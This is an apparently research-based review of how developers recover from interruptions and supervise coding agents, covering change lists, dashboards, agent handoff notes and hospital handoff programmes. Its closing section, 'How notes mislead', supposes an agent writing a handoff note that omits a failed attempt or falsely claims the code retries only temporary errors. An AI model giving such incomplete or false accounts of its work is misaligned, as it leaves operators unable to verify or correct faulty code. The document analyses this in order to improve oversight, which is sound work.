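In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers about how they suspend and resume tasks, and found that the programmers relied heavily on notes in several media. The researchers then ran a laboratory study in which developers resumed interrupted programming tasks with their notes alone or with one of two automatic records of what they had done.

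| Aid | How it organised earlier activity | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Notes alone | However the developer chose | Whatever the developer had written |
| Aggregate record | As a summary of all activity | Names of program elements |
| Chronological record | In the order it happened | Snippets of code |

Developers who had either automatic record completed their tasks twice as often as those who had only notes. The developers strongly preferred the chronological record. The two records differed in order and content, so it is unclear whether developers liked the sequence, the code snippets or the combination.

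An automatic record has a clear advantage over a note because nobody has to guess in advance what will matter later. The result is about whether people completed the task, so it doesn't show how much sooner they got oriented.

The records in DeLine and Parnin's study reminded developers of their own actions. A snippet from an agent's session can inform an operator about an edit they never made or saw, but it can't remind them of it. Coding agents also already keep a complete chronological record in the trace. The study's result is therefore a good reason to keep automatic records, but it gives little help with choosing what to show from a very long trace.

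*Search Timelines* (2025) suggests that people can like a record that doesn't save them time. It tested a timeline of earlier searches and saved documents on people who resumed a library search after seven or eight days. Those with the timeline reported more engagement and better usability than users of an ordinary search page, and felt they had learned more, but they took longer to complete the task. The paper treats the extra time as a sign of engagement, which is reasonable for someone exploring a subject, but an operator with three other agents waiting would probably see it as a drawback.

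### A list of changes or a replay

The experiments closest to an operator's situation involve tasks that keep changing while the person is away. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) had 35 members of the public watch a simulated map of the airspace around a warship, with about 50 aircraft on it at any time. Participants had to report significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft coming within 50 miles, diving or turning towards the ship.

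Each person worked through three 15-minute scenarios, each with about 36 significant changes. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. One or two significant changes happened during a short interruption and five or six during a long one.

St. John and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five versions of the display. They divided catching up into two tasks, noticing which aircraft had changed and working out how it had changed. The versions helped with these tasks to different degrees.

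| Version | Which aircraft changed? | What changed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | User infers it from the current map | User infers it from the current map | 23 seconds per change after an interruption, with many misses |
| Replay | User watches for it | User watches for it | 32 seconds per change, with half of the changes missed |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles during the replay | User watches for it | Fewer misses than the map or the plain replay |
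| Markers only | Red triangles until the user reports the change | User infers it from the current map | Few misses, but the most errors |
| Change list | A row in a table | A short description in the same row | 10 seconds per change, no misses and the fewest errors |

The times exclude the interruption and count only the changes that people reported correctly. The plain replay's average would have been even longer if it had included the changes people never found.

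The replay ran at 20 times normal speed, so it covered a two-minute interruption in six seconds. But it showed 50 aircraft moving at once, most of them doing nothing important. A user looking at one corner of the map could miss a change in another, and then had to restart the replay or guess. People ran the plain replay more than 30 times per scenario, or about six times for every interruption. Even when they spotted a change, they still had to find the aircraft on the current map. With the change list, the computer had already found the changes, and selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map.

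It isn't enough to signal that something has changed. People with markers seldom missed a changed aircraft, but they often had to guess how it had changed, because its current position and speed didn't show whether it had just dived or sped up. Similarly, a coloured dot beside a file that an agent has edited doesn't show what the agent changed.

Users ran replay as often in the third scenario as in the first, even though it had worked poorly for them. St. John and colleagues think people trust displays that look realistic and overestimate their own ability to notice changes, so the fact that an operator likes a display is weak evidence that it helps.

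Scrolling through an agent's trace from top to bottom is much like watching a replay, because the operator has to go through every step in order, including dead ends and routine file reads, and notice the few that matter. The output of an average Claude Code prompt takes ten minutes to read, while a list of six changes, each described in 15 words, would take 23 seconds.

However, the researchers had decided in advance which kinds of change the experiment's list should treat as significant, and the simulation could detect every one. A list of code changes would lack that advantage. In the import session, software can easily report that the agent moved the retry limit to a settings file. It can't as easily detect that the new code also retries records that will never succeed, because nobody defined that kind of mistake beforehand. A list that is quick to read could therefore omit the fault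 the developer most needed to find.

### When the history matters

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) tried to design a better replay for people supervising four simulated drones. They argued that the earlier replay had not highlighted events or let users choose which to watch. The criticism about highlighting is true only of the plain version of that replay, because the other version marked events.

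Two of the three groups had a timeline with an icon for each event, such as a drone arming its weapons or a new threat appearing. One of these groups could click an icon to see the map as it was at that moment. The other could also play any stretch of the timeline at about ten times normal speed. All three groups had a message window that listed critical events in red, so even the "no assistance" group, which had no timeline, had a simple list of changes.

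Nine students took part, each in only one group. During a 35-minute mission, they left six times to spend about two minutes on an unrelated map search in the next room. On return they faced either a simple decision, with one workable response, or a complex one, where the best response depended on what had happened while they were away. For example, a threat might have appeared on a drone's route and then begun to move south. The current map showed where the threat was, but participants had to know it was moving south to see that the drone should go round the north side.

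The timeline made no reliable difference to recovery time. Students with a timeline detected 90% of events, compared with 75% for those without one. Scott and colleagues also report that simple decisions were significantly more accurate with a timeline, but the p-value was 0.102, just above even their lenient threshold of 0.1. The study had too few people to establish whether the timeline helped.

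The students' behavior is more informative than the averages. Students without a timeline looked at the map or the messages and acted at once if the change was obvious. Students with a timeline usually went through both it and the messages first, which probably slowed them down when the change was simple. For complex changes, students who could jump straight to an event tended to recover faster than those who also had the animation. Scott and colleagues think the students with the animation lost time watching the stretches between events. At ten times normal speed, a two-minute absence takes 12 seconds to replay, and most of that is uneventful.

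Several students found the timeline cluttered. They based their decisions mainly on the icons for threats and targets, and used the icons for drone status only when they had to report everything that had happened. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend showing only events related to the operator's goals. They also found that their display did too little to connect past events with the current state.

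For a coding agent, a useful list would therefore include questions, failed tests and unrequested choices, and leave out most of the files the agent read. The order of events will sometimes matter too. If the import agent had tried to separate temporary faults from malformed records and given up, the finished code would contain only the rule it settled on. Knowing about the failed attempt could stop the developer from asking for the same thing again. An operator could read the list first and open the trace only at entries they had questions about.

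### Dashboards and three levels of record

A dashboard keeps information about several tasks in view while the person works on one of them. Matthews, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006) compared two such displays at the edge of an office worker's screen. One showed the most relevant content from each window, and the other showed only that a window had changed. Their results suggest that showing the content improved multitasking more, which is consistent with the airspace experiment.

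Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot for developers with several coding agents. It combines a dashboard with a planning interface and automatic logs. Before any agent starts, the planning interface analyses the tasks and shows which depend on each other or would change the same file. It then proposes an order and divides the tasks among agents, each of which gets its own copy of the code.

The dashboard groups tasks into done, running and next. A task's card blinks yellow when its agent has been inactive for a long time, hits an error or asks a question, which then appears on the card. The card turns green when the agent reports that it has finished, but the task moves to "done" only after the developer confirms the result. Developers answer questions and inspect code in the agent's terminal, which they can open from the card.

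The logs contain three records of different lengths for each session. The last column of the table shows what each record might contain for the import session.

| Record | Contents | Import session (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking summary | One-line progress updates and key events | "Retries added. Waiting for a decision on records that still fail." |
| Session memory | A mid-length document covering context, decisions, progress and important messages | "Moved the retry limit to a settings file. Existing tests pass. All error types trigger a retry." |
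| Raw log | The full record of captured activity, prompts and replies, with times | Every edit, command and message since the session began |

A separate language model writes the two shorter records from the full log, so the developer doesn't have to interrupt the agent to ask for a recap. The developer can read one line to see what an agent needs, open the session memory to learn what it has done, and go to the terminal or raw log for evidence.

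In this example, the one-line summary would let the developer find the session and understand the question, but it wouldn't reveal that the retry rule is faulty. The session memory would reveal the fault if the model included the rule and the developer saw why it was wrong.

### The ParallelPilot trial

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot in mid-August 2026 with 16 developers at one company. Each developer worked on two small applications, a dating service and a shopping site. They used ParallelPilot for one and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot without ParallelPilot for the other, where they could still run several sessions, write notes and create separate copies of the code. The researchers varied which application and which condition came first. Developers had a laptop and two extra monitors in both conditions.

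Each application came with six tickets, which are short descriptions of work to do, and developers had 20 minutes to complete them. The researchers designed the tickets to make coordination matter. Two required changes to the same file, another two had to be done in order, and one called for a product or policy decision.

Ratings in the table run from 1 to 7. The last column shows whether each difference remained statistically significant after Long and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

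| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Switching sessions disrupted my focus | 4.50 | 2.69 | Yes |
| Tracking the agents took mental effort | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| I noticed when agents finished or needed me | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
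| I had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| I knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Borderline |
| My interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| I felt confident steering the agents | 3.69 | 3.81 | No |
| I felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| I trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |
| I felt confident delegating without watching | 4.06 | 4.63 | No |

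The 16 developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot. Fourteen completed all six tickets with it, compared with eight without it. The true gain might be larger, because people who ran out of tickets couldn't complete any more. Of the 16, 14 preferred ParallelPilot to their current setup.

The ratings improved most for noticing that an agent needed attention and for seeing overall progress. The improvement in knowing what each agent was doing was less than half as large and only borderline significant. This pattern fits a tool that helps an operator find the right session more than understand it.

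Developers also felt no more able to direct the agents. When Long and colleagues asked which condition made the output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it. With 16 people, the trial could have missed modest improvements, but it did find large gains in noticing and tracking.

### How much of the gain came from catching up faster?

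Developers in the trial completed more tickets, but the trial can't show that better records helped them catch up faster, or that this was why they completed more. They got the planning interface, the logs and the dashboard together, and Long and colleagues did not time how long anyone took to reorient.

Some of the gain must come from something other than faster reorientation. For the developers who completed every ticket in both conditions, Long and colleagues separated the time before the first agent started from the time afterwards. ParallelPilot saved these developers an average of 3.44 minutes. More than a third of that, 1.27 minutes, was saved before any agent was running, when there was no session to return to. The other 2.17 minutes could include faster reorientation, but also less waiting, quicker responses to alerts and fewer conflicts between agents.

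Differences between individual developers also suggest that planning mattered. Developers whose ratings of coordination rose most with ParallelPilot also tended to gain most in tickets per minute, with a correlation of 0.62. Ratings of monitoring, which included the two questions about switching, did not correlate significantly with tickets completed or speed, but they did correlate with how efficient developers felt. Long and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and 16 people are too few to rule out a benefit from monitoring.

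Developers rated the logs 5.09 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 6.63 for the planning interface and 6.88 for the dashboard. The logs may matter more in longer sessions, because developers had little time to forget anything in 20 minutes.

Of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, mainly by asking about dependencies and conflicting files. This carryover would have narrowed the difference between the conditions, and it suggests that part of the planning benefit comes from a habit developers can learn without any new display.

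The number of tickets completed is also weak evidence of how well developers supervised the agents. The researchers checked that each completed ticket corresponded to a change in the code, but did not require developers to review the code and did not measure how accurately they verified it. The trial would therefore have counted any time saved by skimming as a gain. One developer described "a tendency to just keep going forward" with ParallelPilot and reported being less likely to inspect the work deeply. The trial can't show how common this was or whether it led to more faults.

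Researchers could test whether the records help developers reorient faster by giving every developer the same plan and alerts, and varying only which records they could open on return. Screen recordings like those Long and colleagues made would show when a developer opened a session and what they read before acting.

### What people lose when the tool keeps track

Rebuilding a session's state takes time, but it may keep the operator familiar with the work. Two developers in the trial said that working out what each agent was doing, as they normally did when switching sessions, reinforced their memory of it. This fits the memory theory, in which every retrieval makes a goal easier to recall later. With ParallelPilot, one developer described "giving up my internal representation", and another said they didn't think as hard.

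Developers who rely on summaries instead of working out the state of a task themselves may save time on routine returns to it but need longer when something goes wrong. In a hypothetical case, a summary saves three minutes on each of nine routine returns but adds 20 minutes to a tenth, so the developer saves seven minutes overall. If it added 30 minutes instead, the developer would lose three. The trial was too short to show such a delayed effect.

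Long and colleagues suggest giving people a short path from a summary to the code and decisions behind it, and matching the amount of detail to the task. Changing a database's structure deserves more detail than fixing a typo. ParallelPilot had direct links to the terminal and session memory, but developers felt no more in control. However, they had little reason to follow those links because nobody had to review the code.

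## Handoff notes written by agents

A separate model writes ParallelPilot's session memories from the log. An agent can also write its own record when it stops. This handoff note briefly describes the task's state for whoever takes it up next, whether the returning operator, another developer or another agent. Most experiments on these notes use agents as readers, because researchers can then repeat the same handoff hundreds of times.

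### What the request and the files leave out

Anyone who takes over a task can see the original request and the task's output so far. *Do Not Restart* (2026), a paper on one model taking over from another, points out that these may not show what remains to be done. Suppose an agent had to charge a customer and send an invoice, but stopped after the payment. The request still lists both jobs, so a newcomer working only from it could charge the customer twice. The payment record shows the charge but not whether the invoice was sent. If newcomers decide for themselves what is left, it is hard to tell when they have missed something.

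Code also lacks history that a useful handoff note has to supply. In the import session, the files show the retry rule but not why the agent chose it, which tests the agent ran, or whether it ran them before or after its last edit.

### What a second agent gains from a record

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much extra work an agent does when it takes over a task without such a record. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects with hidden tests that check each solution. All 75 were rated as taking a person 15 minutes to four hours.

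An agent running the Qwen model started each task. KC and Budathoki interrupted it after its first change to the code, after the first test or other check that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed check. Only 31 runs reached the third point, so there were 181 stopping points in all.

At each point, they froze the files and gave them to a second agent with the original task. The second agent also received either the first agent's full trace, a free-form summary, a structured note with fixed fields, or nothing more. They used three models as the second agent, for 2,172 runs in total. In the table, a step is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

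| What the second agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files alone | 99 steps, 46.4% solved | 49 steps, 42.5% solved | 175 steps, 34.3% solved |
| Full trace | 41 steps, 52.5% solved | 21 steps, 49.2% solved | 73 steps, 49.2% solved |
| Summary | 53 steps, 51.4% solved | 33 steps, 44.2% solved | 123 steps, 43.6% solved |
| Structured note | 55 steps, 50.8% solved | 39 steps, 43.6% solved | 125 steps, 44.8% solved |

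Any record of the earlier work cut the median number of steps by 20% to 59% and the total text the model processed by 42% to 63%. Even the long trace reduced the total text, because the agent then spent fewer turns exploring. The reductions persisted when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the handoffs three times each, and when other models started the tasks. The figures exclude the work of writing the notes.

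The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. The full trace reliably helped all three models, but the summaries and structured notes reliably helped only Devstral.

Summaries helped Devstral mainly by keeping it from breaking finished work. At 61 of the stopping points, the first agent had already solved the task. When Devstral received only the files, it broke 14 of these solutions and ended with 47 that worked. With a summary, it broke only one. At the 110 points where the task was unfinished, the summary raised the number solved only from 15 to 18. A note that shows which work is finished, and how the agent checked it, may therefore be as useful as directions for the remaining work.

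Agents that received only the files used the most steps when they took over after a failed check. For Qwen, the median was 122 steps, compared with 101 after the first edit and 93 after the first check. After a failed check, the code contained a response to the failure, but nothing in the files described the failure itself.

### The structured note's fields

KC and Budathoki's structured note has 14 fields. Software fills in half of them from the files and logs, and a language model writes the other half. The columns below are separate lists.

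| Filled in by software | Written by a language model |
|---|---|
| Whether the code has changed | How the agent understood the problem |
| Source files the agent changed | Work it completed |
| Other files it left behind | Evidence it observed |
| Outcome of checks after the latest change | Failures and error messages |
| Last check it ran | Remaining uncertainty |
| Output of that check | Changes that someone may need to undo |
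| Whether the task still needs work | Recommended next action |

The fixed fields gave agents no clear advantage over a free-form summary, since the step counts and solved rates in the first table are close. KC and Budathoki argue that regular fields make a note easier to inspect and reuse. Such fields may help a human reader more than an agent, because a person can spot an empty "failures" field but may not notice that a fluent summary omits the failures.

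### When the record gets in the way

Some agents do better without the record of the previous agent's work. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs between a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one. They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models, one from Anthropic's Claude family and one from OpenAI's GPT family. The second model always received the edited files, but they varied the record that came with them. They tested handoffs in both directions at seven switching points, for a total of 58,000 runs.

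The table shows how much of the gap between the two models each handoff closed. 0% means the pair solved as many tasks as the weaker model alone, and 100% means it solved as many as the stronger model alone.

| Record passed on | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
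| Summary by the second model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| None | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

The stronger models did best with no record of the weaker model's work, while the weaker models did worst without the stronger model's record. Ganz and colleagues conclude that a strong model's record helps a weaker model, but a weak model's record hinders a stronger one, which may repeat its mistakes.

For the Claude pair, passing the full trace to the stronger model cost $1.61 per task and solved 69% of tasks. Starting again with the stronger model would have cost $0.90 per task, including the weaker model's discarded work, and solved 79%. For the GPT pair, continuing was cheaper than starting again but solved fewer tasks.

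These results seem to conflict with *Handoff Debt*, where the full trace helped every model. However, KC and Budathoki's three models were similar in size, so no second agent was far stronger than the first. Both studies found that a record can save effort. Runs with the stronger GPT model averaged 25 steps without a record and 17 with the full trace.

An operator often knows better than the agent what a project needs, much like the stronger model, so the agent's account could draw them into its mistaken approach. This is only an analogy, and a person can't explore a codebase from scratch as easily as a model can. But an operator could guard against being misled by looking at the changes before reading the agent's explanation.

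### Agents that lose their place

Agents can also have trouble resuming their own work. For *Switch-SWE* (2026), Chang, Ma and colleagues gave agents 200 programming tasks, each as a series of requests. The requests for a task came either in a row or with requests for four other unfinished tasks from the same project in between. Each task had its own copy of the code, so work on other tasks could not overwrite it, but all the requests arrived in one conversation.

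When the seven agents had to switch, the share of tasks they solved fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points, with drops ranging from 6 to 15 points. Claude Opus 5, for example, went from 53.5% to 41.5%. The code was exactly as the agent had left it, so keeping the files was not enough to prevent the drop.

In the traces, one agent came back to add a new rule about default values and left an earlier requirement unmet. Another made its repair in the right folder but, when asked to submit it, inspected the changes in all five folders and never produced a usable submission.

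Agents lost 14.9 points when the other tasks involved distant parts of the code and 8.1 points when they involved nearby parts. The memory theory predicts the opposite for people, because similar tasks compete more. The two groups contained different tasks, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but the result is a reason not to assume that agents and people lose track in the same way.

Chang and colleagues then tested a remedy on two models. A filter removed the history of unrelated tasks from the model's input, and a task-state memory added a short record of the current task's goal, constraints, progress, pending work, relevant files and uncertainties.

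| Tasks solved | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No switching, no aids | 46.5% | 49.0% |
| Switching, no aids | 31.5% | 43.0% |
| Switching, with the filter | 42.5% | 46.5% |
| Switching, with the filter and the memory | 47.0% | 48.5% |

Together, the filter and the memory recovered nearly all of the loss for these two models. Most of the recovery came from the filter, and the memory added 4.5 points for one model and 2.0 for the other. Operators who give each task its own session already keep unrelated history away from the agent, so their gains should be closer to those from the memory alone.

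A person who opens an agent's window usually sees the end of the trace first. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with either the end of the trace or an organised note of the same length. All six were better at finding the relevant code with the note. In a second set of 739 artificial tasks, the models had to respect earlier decisions and avoid repeating finished work. The note raised the average score of five of the six models, although all six did best with the complete history.

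The two records were equally long, so the note's advantage must come from its content and organisation. On 148 of the artificial tasks, however, the model that wrote the note had information about which fields the final report would need, which gave the note an unfair advantage.

### An hour of reading or two minutes

All the readers in these experiments were agents, which can process a long trace far faster than a person can. In *Handoff Debt*, the second agent's first prompt had a median of 7,200 characters with the files alone, 87,000 with the full trace and 10,000 with the structured note. The trace added about 80,000 characters and the note about 3,000. At six characters per word, including the space, and the reading speed used earlier, a person would need nearly an hour to read the trace and about two minutes to read the note, or longer if they contained code and error messages.

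A full trace can therefore be the best handoff for an agent but a poor one for an operator who has four minutes to read it. None of the experiments measured whether a note helps a person reorient faster, so they are more useful for showing which information the files leave out, such as failed checks and abandoned attempts, than for choosing a format for people.

### What hospitals found

There is much more evidence on handoffs between hospital doctors at the end of a shift. I-PASS is a programme for improving these handoffs, named after the five parts of its format. The last column lists suggested equivalents for an agent's session.

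| Part | In a hospital | For an agent's session |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Whether the agent is blocked, and how much harm a mistake could do |
| Patient summary | What has happened and the current plan | The request, the changes and the evidence |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Open decisions and remaining work |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | What would follow from each possible answer |
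| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | The operator states their understanding before giving an instruction |

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS with doctors in training at nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. Across 10,740 admissions, they compared a six-month period before I-PASS was introduced with the same calendar months afterwards. Nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two doctors classified each one without knowing which period it came from.

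Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm from medical care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. The rate of harm that better handoffs could not have prevented barely changed, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from hospitals having easier patients in the second period. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, about the same as before.

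The improvement can't be attributed to the written format alone, because the doctors also attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour practice session, senior staff observed them and gave feedback, and posters promoted the programme. Starmer and colleagues could not tell which parts mattered, and they had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before. Handoffs improved at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six.

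Later results are mixed. Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the programme to 32 hospitals (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). Reported handoff-related harm fell by nearly half (ACP Hospitalist, *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation*, 2022).

Six children's intensive care units in Argentina adopted a Spanish version in random order in 2018 and 2019, a stronger design than a before-and-after comparison. Their handoffs became more complete, but the rate of preventable harm stayed at 60.4 cases per 1,000 days in hospital. The margin of error runs from a 26% fall to a 34% rise.

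Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that eight of nine parts of the handoff were still better after 18 months. Readmissions and several complications did not change significantly.

Training people to use a fixed format therefore reliably gets them to pass on more information, but this does not always reduce harm. An operator who receives a bare template from an agent gets none of that training. They also miss the last part of I-PASS unless they tell the agent what they have understood and let it correct them.

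Hospitals have also tried notes written by language models. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the records of 1,600 emergency patients. The model's notes scored 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for doctors' notes. The evaluation found no critical safety risks. Current models may well do better, but ratings of a note don't show whether its readers make good decisions.

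### A note for a stalled session

The import agent could have written the following note when it stopped at 2:20. The note adds a failed attempt to the earlier story.

| Field | Note | What it saves the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Retry failed records up to three times in the import command. The request did not cover records that still fail. | Scrolling back to the prompt |
| Changes | Added retries to the import code. Moved the retry limit into the settings file. | Comparing old and new files to find the edits |
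| Evidence | All existing tests passed at 2:18, after the last edit. No test covers malformed records. | Finding the test output and checking what it covers |
| Failed attempts | Tried to retry only temporary errors. Timeouts and malformed records raise the same type of error, so removed the check. Every error now triggers a retry. | Suggesting the same approach again |
| Open decision | After the last retry, skip the record or abandon the import? If it skips, should the import still report success? | Searching for the question, and a second visit |
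| Uncertainty | Unknown how many records are malformed. Not yet run on real data. | Working out where the risks are |

The note is about 110 words and takes half a minute to read. The developer still has to remember that most failing records will be malformed, because the agent does not know this. But the "failed attempts" field identifies the faulty retry rule and explains it, so the developer can suggest another way to tell the errors apart, such as reading the error message.

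The field describing the failed attempt is the hardest to replace. The developer could recover the goal from the prompt and the changes from the files, but the failed attempt is recorded only in the trace.

The time in the "evidence" field also matters, because tests that passed at 2:05 would not cover an edit the agent made at 2:08.

### How notes mislead

KC and Budathoki read some of their handoffs and found several recurring problems. Some short notes summarized the work but left out a test command or warning that mattered for the next edit. Some agents trusted the first agent's interpretation and continued with an unproductive approach. Agents given full traces sometimes spent effort separating dead ends from useful evidence.

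No format avoided all of these problems. On one task, only the agent with the structured note succeeded. The note identified the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. On another task, the structured note left it unclear whether the code had passed its checks. The agent with that note failed, while the agents with the summary and the full trace succeeded. These are single runs, so chance may have affected the results.

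In the import example, suppose the agent leaves the failed attempt out of its note. The developer sees passing tests and a clear question, answers "skip it", and the faulty rule stays in place. A false claim could do more damage. If the agent wrote that the code retries only temporary errors, even a developer who thought of malformed records would have a reason not to check.

Telling agents to be careful with handoff notes is not enough. KC and Budathoki instructed the second agent in each handoff to treat the notes as history and to verify important claims, but some of these agents still trusted the notes too much.

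A better safeguard is to link each claim to its evidence. The task-state memory in *Switch-SWE* separates the user's requirements, tool output and the agent's own claims. Its entries on constraints and progress refer to the messages they came from, and the software checks that these references are valid. In a note for an operator, "all existing tests passed" could link to the test output, while "no other code uses this setting" would be labeled as only the agent's claim.

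Links solve only part of the problem. In the import session, a link to the passing tests would be genuine but would not reveal the faulty rule. A hurried operator may also treat the link itself as proof and never open it.

Links in a handoff note don't show what the note omits. Software could catch some omissions by flagging any changed file that the note doesn't mention, but it would be harder for it to detect a missing reason or an abandoned attempt that the note leaves out. The operator therefore still has to read the changes when a mistake could do serious harm.
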